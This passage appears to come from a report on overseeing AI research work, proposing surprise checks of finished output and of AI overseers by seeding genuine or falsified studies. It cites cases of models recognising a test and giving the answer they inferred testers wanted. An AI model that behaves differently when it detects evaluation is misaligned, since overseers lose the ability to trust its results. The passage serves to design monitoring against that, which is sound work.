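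Checking randomly chosen finished work also avoids an artificial test that the model might recognise. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified a test and picked the answer they inferred the testers wanted. It would be sensible to keep the results of some surprise checks out of training, so that the system is never rewarded for evading them.

Developers can also run surprise checks on the overseer by slipping studies known to be genuine or falsified into its ordinary work. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. The falsified studies should come from several models and people, because an overseer that catches one author's fakes may miss another's.
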